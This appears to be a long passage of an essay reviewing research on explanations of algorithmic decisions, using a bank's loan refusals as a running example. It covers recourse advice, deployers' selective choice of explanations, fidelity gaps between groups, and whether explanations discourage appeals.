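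This information will not help her qualify next year unless she can stay put for a long time. But it does help her argue that the rule favours homeowners, an argument she could not start if she knew only that she should earn $15,000 more. The bank might reply that people who move less often are more likely to repay, and she would need repayment data to judge whether that justifies six points.

Suresh and colleagues' objection to such advice can be put more strongly: the advice upholds existing hierarchies. People with the means to follow it get their loans, people without the means seem to have failed through lack of effort, and the rule stays in place. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) gives this some support. It reports that methods for generating such advice can substantially underestimate disparities when they ignore the limits on what each person can change, and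 it warns that this risks "reframing structural disparities as individual failures". The solutions it considers include sharing the burden with governments, which a bank's letter to an applicant could not achieve.

Defenders of individual advice can reply that many applicants want practical help first. A renter who needs a car loan by spring may have little use for a critique of how banks treat renters. *Setting the Right Expectations* (2023) says that recourse gives people agency against adverse outcomes, including incorrect and discriminatory ones. Huang and Grote describe other philosophers' related argument that people can plan their lives only if they understand how to get what they need from institutions. Recourse can also involve changing a bank's rule as well as its letters. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) describes earlier work that trained models to make the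 cost of recourse more equal between groups.

Some evidence suggests that people like specific advice. Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, asked people recruited online to act as career counsellors for students whose internship applications had failed. The participants chose courses to help each student reapply successfully as soon as possible. Sometimes they saw a counterfactual explanation, which gave one set of improvements that would have been enough, and sometimes they saw reason codes, a ranked list of the three most important skills. The algorithm that produced the explanations had no information about when the courses ran.

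Of the 100 participants in the analysis, 74% preferred the counterfactual explanations, but these did not significantly raise the success rate of applications (78.5%, against 77.2% with reason codes). When the recommended courses ran late, participants who followed the counterfactuals took an average of 2.90 semesters to succeed, compared with 2.47 for those who had the reason codes. The reason codes, a ranked list, were vaguer but left participants freer to work around the timetable. In a later experiment, showing two counterfactuals raised the success rate, but students still waited longer than with reason codes when the timetable was awkward.

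These results give defenders of practical advice less support than the 74% suggests, because people did not prefer what worked best for them. The experiment also offered only two kinds of help with reapplying, so nobody could choose evidence that the internship's selection rule was unfair. And the participants were advising invented students, so they had no grievance of their own.

Advice can also stop working because people follow it. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, point out that when many applicants act on their recommendations, the data change. The organisation may then refit its model to the new data and change the requirements that applicants have to meet. According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues had already proposed a remedy in which the law would treat a counterfactual explanation as a promise. A bank would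 have to lend to anyone who made the recommended changes, even if its model had since changed, which would shift the risk from the applicant to the bank.

A letter could in principle contain both advice and evidence about the rule. Huang and Grote argue that a single counterfactual cannot provide both, because the features that are illegitimate grounds for a decision tend to be ones people cannot easily change, such as race or age. Length of residence is an intermediate case, since our applicant can wait three years and can also object to the rule. But the bank may face a complaint if it tells her about the six-point gap, and according to the interest-convergence argument, this kind of conflict leads to a shortage of explanations.

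### How much choice larger models leave

The number of possible explanations grows quickly as models get larger. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) applied four explanation methods to the same model's prediction for the same person in a standard income dataset. A version of SHAP attributed a large share of the prediction to the first of twelve features, while DiCE, a counterfactual method, attributed the largest share to the ninth. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person.

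Bordt and colleagues anticipate the objection that these methods do not really conflict because they measure different things. They reply that this is their point, since nothing in the mathematics establishes which measurement the applicant should receive. This seems right about the question "Why did you refuse me?", which is vague enough to have many answers. Precise questions pose less of a problem. For example, "Would you have approved me without the late payment?" has one correct answer for any given model, and the bank can find it by running the model again.

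Explanations also depend on which model the bank trained. Bordt and colleagues fitted a linear regression and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to the same medical data. The models agreed on 94% of test cases, but their SHAP explanations could differ even when their predictions matched. For a typical person in the German credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactual explanations that worked for one model also worked for another that had reached the same decision. So when a bank chooses between two equally accurate models, it is also choosing, probably without noticing, which explanations it will later give people.

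These demonstrations show that a deployer can have a great deal of choice, but not how often lenders exploit it. They use small public datasets, and Bordt and colleagues say that methods sometimes give very similar results. Bordt and colleagues expect much of their criticism not to apply to models that people can read directly, though they know of no research that tests this where interests conflict. The lending model suggests that readability is not enough on its own, because a bank that keeps the formula secret and sends only a letter can still choose the counterfactual and the comparison group.

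### Why it matters who chooses

Barocas and colleagues do not assume that decision makers are dishonest. Their argument is roughly this:

1. An explanation has to leave things out, because a complete model would overwhelm most people and firms want to keep their models secret.
2. Deciding what to leave out requires assumptions about what the applicant wants and what she could change.
3. The decision maker makes those assumptions, and neither the law nor the technical proposals settle most of them.
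4. So an explanation meant to return some power to the applicant also gives the decision maker a new power, which it can use for her benefit or its own.

Even a well-meaning bank cannot easily avoid this, because to give our applicant useful advice it would have to know whether she can change jobs, whether her landlord will renew the lease and whether she is caring for a relative. The bank would have to intrude on her life to respect her choices, which Barocas and colleagues call an autonomy paradox.

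Bordt and colleagues distinguish between cooperative and adversarial settings. In cooperative settings, such as when engineers debug a model, the provider and the recipient of an explanation want the same thing. In adversarial settings they want different things, and providers can pick whichever plausible explanation suits their own interests. Bordt and colleagues conclude that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable for legal transparency duties in adversarial settings. Popoola and Sheppard review studies showing that explanations can be made to hide unfairness.

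Treating a loan refusal as a typical adversarial case is a little too simple. Huang and Grote's distinction between cooperative recourse and adversarial contestation works better, because the same bank and applicant can be in both situations at once. This suggests that the applicant has more reason to trust the bank's advice about income than its failure to mention a late payment.

Even recourse is not always cooperative, as the interest-rate example shows. *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities* notes that explanations for consumers remain rare, suggests this may be because there is no way to make money from them, and proposes combining them with targeted advertising. If a lender earned money from advertisements for training courses, it would profit more from the explanation "increase your income" than from "check your payment record".

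Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, argue that explaining machine decisions to the people affected mostly benefits the decision maker, whatever the explanations contain. In law, they say, having to give reasons makes a human decision maker more careful, supports people's right to challenge a decision, respects their autonomy and strengthens the decision maker's authority. Requiring explanations does not make a machine more careful, so they think that explaining its outputs does little except strengthen authority.

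But people at the bank chose to count length of residence, and they could feel that pressure. If they had to publish the gap between owners and renters, they might reconsider the rule. Advice such as "Earn $15,000 more" would put no such pressure on them. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues' argument is therefore much stronger against individual advice than against explanations of the rule.

### Proposals for limiting the deployer's choice

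One response is to require the provider to state how far its explanation holds. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with Bordt and colleagues' paper, proposes a card to accompany each explanation. In its example, a bank advises a 32-year-old to increase her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She will probably assume that saving even more cannot hurt and that the advice will still hold when she is 34. Both assumptions might be false if the model is complicated, and she has no way to tell.

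The card would list which changes leave the advice valid and which might not. Our applicant's card could say that an income of $55,000 or more is enough as long as she has no further late payments and stays at her address, and that she would need $65,000 if she moved. Günther and colleagues also prove that a counterfactual gives no reliable information about a model's behaviour if there is no such region of stability around it or around the applicant's own data.

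A card would have prevented the failed application after her move, and it would make the bank's claims specific enough for someone to hold the bank to them. But the bank would still choose which counterfactual to put on the card, so the card does more to prevent misunderstanding than to prevent selective explanation. Günther and colleagues suggest that cards could help companies comply with the European Union's AI Act. The provision they emphasise requires developers of high-risk systems to make them clear enough for deployers to interpret, and it applies to stand-alone systems from December 2027. The deployer here is the bank, so the provision would help the bank before it helped the applicant. She would have to rely on a separate right to an explanation, which applies only in some circumstances.

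Huang and Grote propose letting decision subjects put a limited number of "what if" queries to the model, with help from a case worker who understands the law and the statistics. Our applicant could ask what would have happened without the late payment, or with a homeowner's eight years. The bank could no longer limit her explanation to income, and she could use things she knows about herself that the bank doesn't.

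The limit on queries is a serious weakness. Someone who suspects discrimination may need to test combinations, because a model might reject a woman who isn't white and change its decision only if both her race and her sex were changed. Three yes-or-no characteristics can be changed in seven combinations, and ten in 1,023. But unlimited queries could reveal the model or other people's private data. If the bank gave exact scores, our applicant would need only three queries to work out the weight of every feature in the lending model. Huang and Grote accept that privacy, trade secrets and the cost of case workers may count against their proposal. They also acknowledge that already privileged people may be better at using such information to game the model.

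Bordt and colleagues argue that an outside examiner who can query a model should ignore the deployer's explanations and test the decisions directly, with data she chooses. An examiner could run a large sample of renters and owners through the lending model and find the gap without the bank's help. This seems the best way to get evidence about the rule, but our applicant would still need an explanation to learn what to do next or whether her own record contained a mistake.

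### Deliberate selection and unintended defaults

Selective explanation is also called *explanation hacking*. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh argue in *Explanation Hacking* (2024) that explanations designed for recourse are open to this problem, and that explanations should aim at understanding instead. Huang and Grote doubt that this would be enough to let people contest decisions. If race was not the main reason a bank refused an applicant, an explanation of the main reason would leave it out. But she would still have grounds for complaint if the bank would have approved an otherwise identical person of another race.

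Someone at the bank might deliberately compare several true explanations and pick the one least likely to cause trouble. But the same letter could result when nobody wants to hide anything or even realises they are making a choice. A programmer might install a popular package, use the average of the training data as the baseline and let the spread of that data determine which change is "nearest". The applicant would then hear about her income but not her late payment.

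Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, show how such assumptions get into the methods themselves. They note that the developers of explanation methods, who mostly have technical backgrounds, build in their own ideas about what an explanation is. They compared four closely related methods for explaining neural networks. One defines an explanation as a sum of contributions from the inputs that approximates the output. Another can explain an input only relative to a reference point. Small technical changes can therefore alter what a method assumes. They drew their evidence from the papers that introduced the methods, so it shows that the assumptions exist but not that they favour engineers over applicants.

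Wider participation seems a good way to correct unintended defaults, because the bank may have no strong reason to keep them. Applicants could say that they want to be compared with people who only just passed, or that moving house every two years is normal where they live. They could also ask for the payment record to appear in every letter. Barocas and colleagues recommend related research on what earlier applicants with similar starting points actually did to succeed.

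Participation is a weaker remedy for deliberate selection. A bank that only consults a panel can still choose its explanations case by case. If the panel shared in the decision, it could insist that the bank fix the comparison group and the rule for choosing counterfactuals in advance, so that nobody could adjust them for an awkward case. But someone outside the bank would have to check that it complied. Barocas and colleagues propose that decision makers at least disclose how they generate explanations, and suggest exploring a legal duty to act in the applicant's interests, like the duty a lawyer owes a client. Either could constrain a bank unwilling to cooperate.

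Many real cases are probably partly accidental and partly deliberate. A bank might adopt a default explanation by accident, notice that complaints have fallen and see no reason to change it. Applicants on a panel could point out what the letters omit, but by then the bank would benefit from the omission and have a reason to resist them.

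## Are explanations less accurate or less usable for some groups?

A bank that stopped picking convenient explanations could still serve some applicants worse than others. Even if it used the same explanation method and a fixed baseline for everyone, its explanations might be wrong more often for renters than for homeowners. Or they might be equally accurate for both groups but harder for renters to understand or act on.

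### What a good average can hide

Suppose the bank replaces its lending formula with a neural network, a model built from layers of simple connected units, and builds a surrogate model to explain it. The bank tests the surrogate on 1,000 past applicants, 900 of them homeowners and 100 renters. The surrogate reaches the same decision as the network for 95% of the owners and 70% of the renters. Average fidelity is high, at 92.5% (855 + 70 = 925 matches), but 30 of the 100 renters would get an explanation from a surrogate that would have decided their case the other way.

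*The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measures fidelity gaps in two ways. The first subtracts the worst-served group's fidelity from the overall average, which for the bank gives 92.5 − 70 = 22.5 percentage points. The second averages the differences between each pair of groups. The bank has only one pair, so this gap is 95 − 70 = 25 points. The first measure depends on the share of applicants who rent. If half of them rented, the average would fall to 82.5% and the gap to 12.5 points, even though fidelity for renters would still be 70%.

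### What an auditor would get wrong

An auditor might study the surrogate to find out whether the bank treats owners and renters alike. Balagopalan and colleagues prove a short theorem about when this works. Write B(x) for the network's decision about person x and S(x) for the surrogate's, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, and let e(x) be the surrogate's error. Then:

S(x) = B(x) + e(x)

owner–renter gap in S = owner–renter gap in B + (average e for owners − average e for renters)

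Averaging the first line over each group and subtracting gives the second. The surrogate therefore shows the true gap in approval rates only if its average error is the same for both groups.

Suppose the network approves 60% of owners and 40% of renters. The surrogate's 45 errors about owners are split almost evenly between wrong approvals and wrong refusals, so they nearly cancel out. If all 30 errors about renters are wrong approvals, the surrogate approves 70% of renters. The auditor would conclude that the bank favours renters by about 10 points, when it favours owners by 20. If the 30 errors are instead split evenly between wrong approvals and wrong refusals, the auditor sees a gap close to the correct 20 points, even though the same number of renters are misinformed.

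So the theorem is about errors that lean in one direction, which the percentage of matching decisions can't reveal. In one of Balagopalan and colleagues' tests, on income data, the explanations matched the model 20.6 points less often for one sex than for the other, but the groups' average errors differed by only 0.8 points. The explanations would hardly have misled an auditor comparing group averages, but they would have misled many individuals.

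An auditor who has the bank's decisions can calculate the approval gap without a surrogate, and needs an explanation only to find out what causes it. In *Explainability for fair machine learning*, Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020) adapted Shapley values for this purpose. Their version assigns each of the model's features a share of the gap between two groups, and the shares add up to the whole gap. They then retrained an income model so that its output no longer depended on sex. The share for sex fell to zero, but the gap between men and women barely moved, from 0.193 to 0.184, because the model now relied more on marital status and family relationship. An auditor who looked only at the share for sex would have missed the remaining gap, but the sum of the shares still showed it.

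### How large the measured gaps are

Two teams published measurements in 2022. Balagopalan and colleagues trained a neural network and a logistic regression on each of four standard research datasets. A logistic regression converts a weighted sum, like the lending score, into a probability. The table shows the average gap between groups, in percentage points, when LIME explained the models' outputs.

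| What the model predicts | Groups | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Sex | 2.4 | 20.6 |
| Law student passes the bar exam | Race (five groups) | 1.5 | 12.2 |
| Patient dies in intensive care | Sex | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Defendant reoffends | Race (two groups) | 0.3 | 2.4 |

Explanations for the worst-served racial group of law students scored 21.4 points below the average when the model was a neural network. But most of the gaps in the table are under three points, and the large ones all involve neural networks. This makes sense because LIME fits a linear model near each case, and a logistic regression is already close to linear. The size of a gap also depends on the measure. For the income network, the gap shrank from 20.6 points to 3.0 when Balagopalan and colleagues tested how well the explanations separated people the network put in different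 categories, without relying on a single cut-off.

They also tested two kinds of surrogate that imitate a model across all inputs. How often a surrogate's decisions matched the model's differed between groups by at most 7.4 percentage points. SHAP had no gap when it used every feature, because its attributions always add up to the model's output. Gaps appeared when they limited the number of features, as a bank must do if its letter has room for only a few reasons.

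Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, tested six explanation methods on data on German credit applications, students' grades and reoffending. They measured several aspects of quality, including fidelity, how much an explanation changes when the inputs change slightly (stability), and how many features it treats as important (sparsity). Of 162 comparisons between groups, 30 (18.5%) showed a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce about eight at the usual 5% threshold, so some of the differences are probably real, although the tests overlap too much for an exact comparison.

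Eleven of the 30 differences were in sparsity, which Dai and colleagues don't consider unfair in itself, since a model may use more information about one group. Without those eleven, 19 of 126 comparisons (15%) were significant. Most comparisons found no significant difference, but each was based on only five runs, and Dai and colleagues suggest that variation between runs hid some real differences.

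SHAP showed fidelity differences more often than any other method in Dai and colleagues' study, but none in Balagopalan and colleagues'. The two teams measured different things. Balagopalan and colleagues tested whether an explanation reproduces the model's output. For the neural networks, Dai and colleagues added random noise to everything outside the explanation's top five features and measured how much the output changed. A large change means the explanation left out something important. This second test is closer to what an applicant needs, because her letter gives only a few reasons, not the contribution of every feature.

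More recent work mostly studies other kinds of gap. Popoola and Sheppard use their own measure to compare how stable explanations are for different groups. On reoffending data, they found no significant difference between groups with SHAP (p = 0.96), but a strong one when they averaged SHAP with LIME (p = 0.002). Because the result depends so much on the explanation method, it is hard to interpret as a fact about how the model treats people. They also list explanations from large language models as an open problem, including chains of thought that might be biased even when the answers are not. The measured gaps come from much smaller models that use tabular data, so they are a poor guide to what a bank would find if it used a chatbot company's model.

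### Whether the gaps do harm

Dai and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a diagnostic model wrongly relies on which hospital a patient attends. The explanations for men reveal this, so doctors ignore the model and use their own judgement. For women, the explanations wrongly attribute the model's predictions to fever and heart rate, so doctors trust the model and misdiagnose more women.

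Balagopalan and colleagues simulated a law-school admissions officer who sees a prediction and an explanation for each applicant. As the fidelity gap between men and women grew, so did the gap in how often the officer made the right decision. They estimate that, with 60,000 applicants a year, the explanations alone would cause more than 200 to be wrongly admitted or rejected. They based the simulated officer's tendency to be swayed by explanations on user studies of a different task, and they say that studies with real users are needed to find out whether people behave this way.

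### Where the gaps come from

The obvious suspect is a shortage of data about small groups. Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, tested this against three other possible causes by generating data on 20,000 imaginary people, changing one thing at a time and explaining the resulting models with LIME. These were the largest gaps between groups for neural networks:

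| Cause | What it would mean for the bank | Largest gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Small sample | Few renters in the training data | 1.6 |
| Omitted variable | The data lack something that affects repayment | 1.6 |
| Covariate shift | The renters in the training data are unlike those who now apply | 4.5 |
| Concept shift | The same fact predicts repayment differently for renters and owners | 27.6 |

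Concept shift, where a feature is related to the outcome differently in different groups, produced by far the largest gaps. For example, a short time at an address might be a warning sign for an owner but mean nothing for a renter whose lease has ended. Including group membership in the network's inputs narrowed the gaps under concept shift but widened them with small samples or covariate shift. A lender that is not allowed to use sex or race in its model could not include that information.

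The sizes depend on how strong Mhasawade and colleagues made each effect, so the table does not show which cause is most common in real lending. They also used the same income data as Balagopalan and colleagues and still found gaps of 4.6 to 7.8 points when they trained on equal numbers of men and women. They treated men as the disadvantaged group in this dataset because men's incomes were harder to predict. Balagopalan and colleagues likewise found that the group with the worst explanations was not always the minority.

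Researchers disagree about whether a gap in explanation quality between groups shows that the model is biased. Zhao, Wang and Derr (2023), in *Fairness and Explainability*, treat better explanations for one group as a sign of bias in the model. But Balagopalan and colleagues found gaps even for models whose predictions were nearly equal across groups. One model of deaths in intensive care gave men and women almost the same rate of positive predictions, yet a decision tree imitating it had a gap of 8.1 points on one measure. A fidelity gap is therefore a reason to investigate the model, but the explanation method could equally be the cause.

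### What reduced them

Balagopalan and colleagues tried several remedies, with mixed results. Retraining LIME's local models with extra weight on the cases they had got wrong reduced gaps for neural networks on three datasets, but not on the reoffending data. Balancing the groups before building a decision tree did not generally help, and in one case it made the gap much larger.

Changing the model worked better, at least on one measure. Training the law-student network to make more equal predictions for different races reduced the tree's gap in matching decisions from 7.4 points to 0.8. However, on the measure that doesn't depend on a cut-off, the gap rose from 5.8 points to 7.0. Pushing for nearly equal predictions also produced a network that was almost useless, because it predicted that more than 99% of students would pass.

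Popoola and Sheppard report that their training method, which penalises a model when its explanations depend on the group used as a baseline, cut disparities in explanations by 65–83% on four standard datasets. On reoffending data, training for fair outcomes alone increased the disparity in explanations by 14%, while training for both fair outcomes and fair explanations reduced it by 24%. So a bank that makes its approval rates fair may still have disparities in its explanations.

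The bank in the example could also close the gap by making its surrogate as unreliable for owners as it is for renters, which would help nobody. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that where there is a trade-off, it may be better to choose the explanation model with the highest fidelity for the worst-served group.

### Checking the 2026 survey against its sources

Popoola and Sheppard survey more than 300 publications and explain the gaps differently. They argue that minorities are under-represented in training data, which makes explanations less accurate for them and the resulting advice harder to follow. For the claim about accuracy, they rely on Begley and colleagues, who they say found less faithful and less stable explanations for minority patients. But Begley and colleagues used data on income and reoffending, not patients, and they were explaining unfair predictions, not comparing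 the quality of explanations. Simulations by Mhasawade and colleagues also suggest that a group's small numbers in the training data matter less than the survey implies.

Other citations have similar problems. Popoola and Sheppard cite Mhasawade and colleagues for the finding that SHAP and LIME can each miss disparities that show up when the two are combined, but Mhasawade and colleagues tested only LIME. Popoola and Sheppard also misdescribe one of the measures proposed by Zhao and colleagues. They say it compares the average quality of explanations across everyone in each group, but the original measure includes only people whose explanations are among the best, such as the top half. It could therefore miss the disparity if a bank's worst explanations all went to renters, as long as renters also got their share of good ones.

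These mistakes matter for the survey's evidence on recourse and comprehension, much of which it reports second-hand, so that evidence is best treated as a list of studies worth reading. They don't undermine the survey's own arguments.

### When the same advice costs more to follow

An explanation can be accurate and still be less useful to one person than to another. For example, a renter and an owner might each earn $30,000, have no late payments and have lived at their address for two years. Under the simple lending formula from earlier, both score 6 − 0 + 2 = 8, and the bank tells both to earn $10,000 more. The owner does so and scores 8 − 0 + 2 = 10, which is enough. The renter lives in subsidised housing reserved for people earning less than $35,000. When her pay rises she has to move, her years at the address drop to zero, and she scores 8 − 0 + 0 = 8. To qualify, she would need to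 earn $20,000 more than her original income, twice the increase the owner needed.

Popoola and Sheppard define fairness in recourse as equal average cost. If c(x) is what it would cost a refused person x to win approval, then for any two groups a and b:

average c(x) for refused people in a ≈ average c(x) for refused people in b

They report that Ustun and colleagues (2019) found some groups would have to change more than others to get a better decision from credit and reoffending models, and that Gupta and colleagues (2019) trained models to equalise the change required across groups with a small loss of accuracy.

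It is hard to decide what c(x) should measure. If the bank counts only the income each person is short of, the renter and the owner both need $10,000 more, and the definition is satisfied. Causal critics object that changing one thing changes others, and that these effects can differ between groups. Popoola and Sheppard report that von Kügelgen and colleagues (2022) showed that, for this reason, a model can place unequal burdens on groups even if its predictions would stay the same if a person's group were different. The critics seem to be right, but their approach requires the bank to know how people's circumstances affect one another, and a table of past loans doesn't show that a pay rise can make someone lose her home.

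The definition also ignores how many people in each group need recourse. A bank that refused half of all renters and a tenth of owners would satisfy it if reversing the decision were, on average, about as hard for the refused renters as for the refused owners. Refusal rates therefore need to be checked separately.

### Whether people understand what they are told

Popoola and Sheppard argue that giving two groups equal attributions does not make them equally able to understand an explanation and act on it. They call this equal ability "epistemic fairness" and say that no existing metric measures it. The subsidised-housing example supports their argument, since two people with identical attributions can be in very different positions.

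They also claim that equal attributions are *necessary* for epistemic fairness, which is much less convincing. In the earlier example, the average renter has spent two years at an address and the average owner eight. With a baseline of six, a truthful explanation gives the average renter −4 for length of residence and the average owner +2. To make these equal, the bank would have to change its rule or misreport it, and misreporting would hide what renters might want to challenge. People in different situations may also need to hear different things. Zhao and colleagues were wary of comparing explanations directly because explanations naturally vary and people disagree about which differences are unfair.

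The evidence on comprehension is thinner than the evidence on fidelity. Popoola and Sheppard say that Lünich and Keller (2024) found that comprehension varied widely with education, but elsewhere they describe the same study as being about whether students *perceived* simpler explanations as fairer. They also describe a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues in two ways, first as a study of if-then rules and then as evidence that non-experts misread SHAP charts by taking important features to be causes. An applicant who made that mistake might see a long bar for "years at address" and conclude that the bank has shown that moving house makes people miss payments, when the chart shows only how the model reached its score.

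Some barriers to using an explanation would remain even if it were better worded. Popoola and Sheppard cite research suggesting that members of marginalised groups are less likely to challenge an automated decision, even when the explanation is clear, because of the power others hold over them. They also point out that people who have been treated badly by automated systems may reasonably distrust an accurate explanation.

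Their list of barriers covers framing, education, money, power and trust, but leaves out language and disability. A bar chart is of little use to an applicant whose screen reader can't describe it, and a letter in English may be of little use to someone who speaks mainly Bengali. To measure such differences, researchers would need to give the same explanations to people from several groups and test what each group understood. Popoola and Sheppard recommend a similar test as the last step of an audit. Participants from affected groups would try to identify the main reason for a decision and say how they would contest it. Since most user studies recruit from a narrow, largely Western population, few existing results can replace such a test.

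### Which gaps affected people could find

Renters could not discover the 25-point fidelity gap by talking to one another, because each sees one explanation and the 30 with a wrong one have nothing to compare it with. Finding the gap requires access to the model, records of who rents, and enough cases to tell a real difference from chance. Balagopalan and colleagues did not examine combinations of attributes, such as race and sex, because the groups would have been too small.

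Popoola and Sheppard try to address the problem of small groups by pulling each group's result towards the average. The group's own data get a weight of n/(n + λ), where n is the number of people in the group and λ is a number the researcher chooses. With 10 people and λ = 40, the group's own data count for only 20% of its result. This prevents false alarms, but it would also make a small group with terrible explanations look fairly normal. Only more data can properly solve this, though interviews with the 10 people might reveal a problem.

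Affected people could contribute more by telling the bank which groups to compare. Someone has to decide that renters and owners are worth comparing, and the standard datasets mostly offer only sex and race as groupings. Seasonal workers might suggest a comparison that no analyst had considered, because they know that frequent moves are normal in their work. That knowledge would also be a clue to concept shift, which the bank could check for in its repayment records.

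The people who have to follow advice may be the best source on how hard it is to follow. Tenants in subsidised housing know about the income limit, and could tell the bank that "earn $10,000 more" is bad advice for them. They could also show where a letter confuses them, if the bank tested what they had understood rather than just asking whether the letter seemed clear. The bank would still need its own data to find out how many applicants were in the same position.

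## Do explanations help people challenge decisions, or make them accept them?

An applicant who understands a bank's refusal letter still has to decide whether to appeal. One participant in the workshops for *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020) said, "You need the explanation to make the appeal." Another view in the workshops was that an explanation might show there was no reason to appeal. Both could be true if explanations lead people to appeal only when they have good grounds. It would be more worrying if explanations discouraged everyone, including applicants the bank was wrong about.

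### The Dublin court study

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had used AI to help decide their case and had ruled against them. Some participants read how the AI worked, others read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation. The main results are in ResponseSource's November 2026 press release, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*.

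On seven-point scales, cognitive trust (confidence that the process was reliable) averaged 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Affective (emotional) trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. Intention to appeal fell substantially, from 5.26 without an explanation to 4.46 with an explanation of the process and 4.33 with an explanation of the outcome, but people who got an explanation still leaned towards appealing on average.

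The researchers think explanations build trust by making the process seem fair. Feeling respected accounted for 61–72% of the link between explanations and trust. Respect matters in itself, and *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* treats respecting litigants' dignity as a benefit of letting them contest decisions, separate from correcting errors. But a letter from a court could make someone feel respected without helping her find a mistake.

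The published results don't separate correct from incorrect rulings in the imagined cases, so the explanations may have spared people a hopeless appeal or put off people who should have appealed. The participants also faced no legal fees or deadlines, so their intentions may be a poor guide to what litigants do. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) describes a survey in which 245 users of online platforms had chosen not to appeal against the removal of their content. Some didn't know how to appeal, and others expected no reply.

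The two kinds of explanation had similar effects, which fits an older result. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) found in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* that explanation style affected people's sense of justice mainly when they saw several styles. Real litigants and loan applicants usually see only one.

### Why fewer appeals could be good or bad

Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 applicants, 100 of them wrongly, and tests two refusal letters. The soothing letter is polite and describes the process. The informative letter shows each applicant her records and how they affected her score.

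| What the bank sends | Appeals by the 100 wrongly refused | Appeals by the 900 rightly refused | Total appeals | Errors nobody challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 40 | 360 | 400 | 60 |
| Soothing letter | 30 | 270 | 300 | 70 |
| Informative letter | 75 | 225 | 300 | 25 |

Both letters cut appeals by a quarter. The soothing letter discourages everyone equally, while the informative letter nearly doubles the number of errors found. Either kind of explanation could produce an overall fall in the intention to appeal, like the one in the Dublin study.

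### What happens when the AI is wrong

Some experiments vary whether the AI is right, but they mostly ask people to judge its answers to factual questions, not decisions about themselves. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 US adults eight questions each, with answers from an invented AI system. Half the answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to sources, and some with both.

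In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) used science and mathematics problems from an Indian entrance exam, which most of their participants could not solve. Half the AI's answers were wrong. One group of 25 people saw only the answers, and another saw one-sided explanations supporting each answer. The other three groups saw arguments for and against the answer, the model's reasoning trace (the text it generated before answering), or a summary of that trace.

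| Experiment | What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers (%) | Accepted wrong answers (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Nothing | 67.2 | 78.2 | −11.0 |
| | Explanation | 78.2 | 82.8 | −4.6 |
| | Sources | 73.4 | 68.2 | +5.2 |
| | Explanation and sources | 79.9 | 76.9 | +3.0 |
| Palod and colleagues | Nothing | 60.4 | 54.2 | +6.2 |
| | One-sided explanation | 74.0 | 58.0 | +16.0 |
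| | Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | +20.8 |
| | Reasoning trace | 75.0 | 54.0 | +21.0 |
| | Summary of the trace | 66.0 | 51.0 | +15.0 |

(Some differences in the first experiment are negative because Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong.)

In both experiments, explanations that argued only for the answer made people accept more wrong answers. But they increased acceptance of right answers by more, so people became somewhat better at telling the two apart. The explanations therefore did more than persuade, though this does little to help someone who receives a wrong decision.

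Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against helped people both accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones. In their figures, summaries of the reasoning also did both, though less strongly. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the rise from 54.2% to 58.0% amounts to about four judgements. Chance could easily produce that difference, or even the fall to 46.9%.

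The larger experiment bears more directly on whether people challenge decisions, because participants could write a follow-up question if the answer did not satisfy them. When the AI gave a wrong answer without sources, 65.3% of participants wrote a follow-up question if the answer had no explanation, but only 27.6% did if it had one. Explanations reduced follow-up questions almost as much when the AI was wrong as when it was right.

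Sources reduced acceptance of wrong answers, even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, for instance by giving population figures that did not support its conclusion (69.7%, against 83.3% when the explanation was consistent). Only three of the twelve wrong explanations contained contradictions, and Kim and colleagues did not plan them, so other features of those questions may have contributed to the difference. Small mistakes are probably harder to catch. In an experiment on reporting illegal online content, *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) found that AI errors close to the right answer reduced people's accuracy the most.

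Our loan applicant has an advantage over these participants, because she may know whether she paid on time. In the entrance-exam experiment, people who said they immediately knew the answer judged the AI correctly 80% of the time without any explanation. The applicant can compare the bank's payment record with what she remembers, but if the bank shows her only a fluent summary, she is more like someone facing an exam question she can't solve.

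### Explanations with nothing in them

An explanation might reassure people simply by being there. *Beyond Satisfaction* tested this with 189 people, who practised choosing when fictional people should start drawing US Social Security pensions. After each attempt, they all learned the best age. A third also got a real reason, for example that someone with a long life should file later to get larger monthly payments. Another third got an empty explanation, such as that filing at 70 would bring the most benefits. The rest got no explanation.

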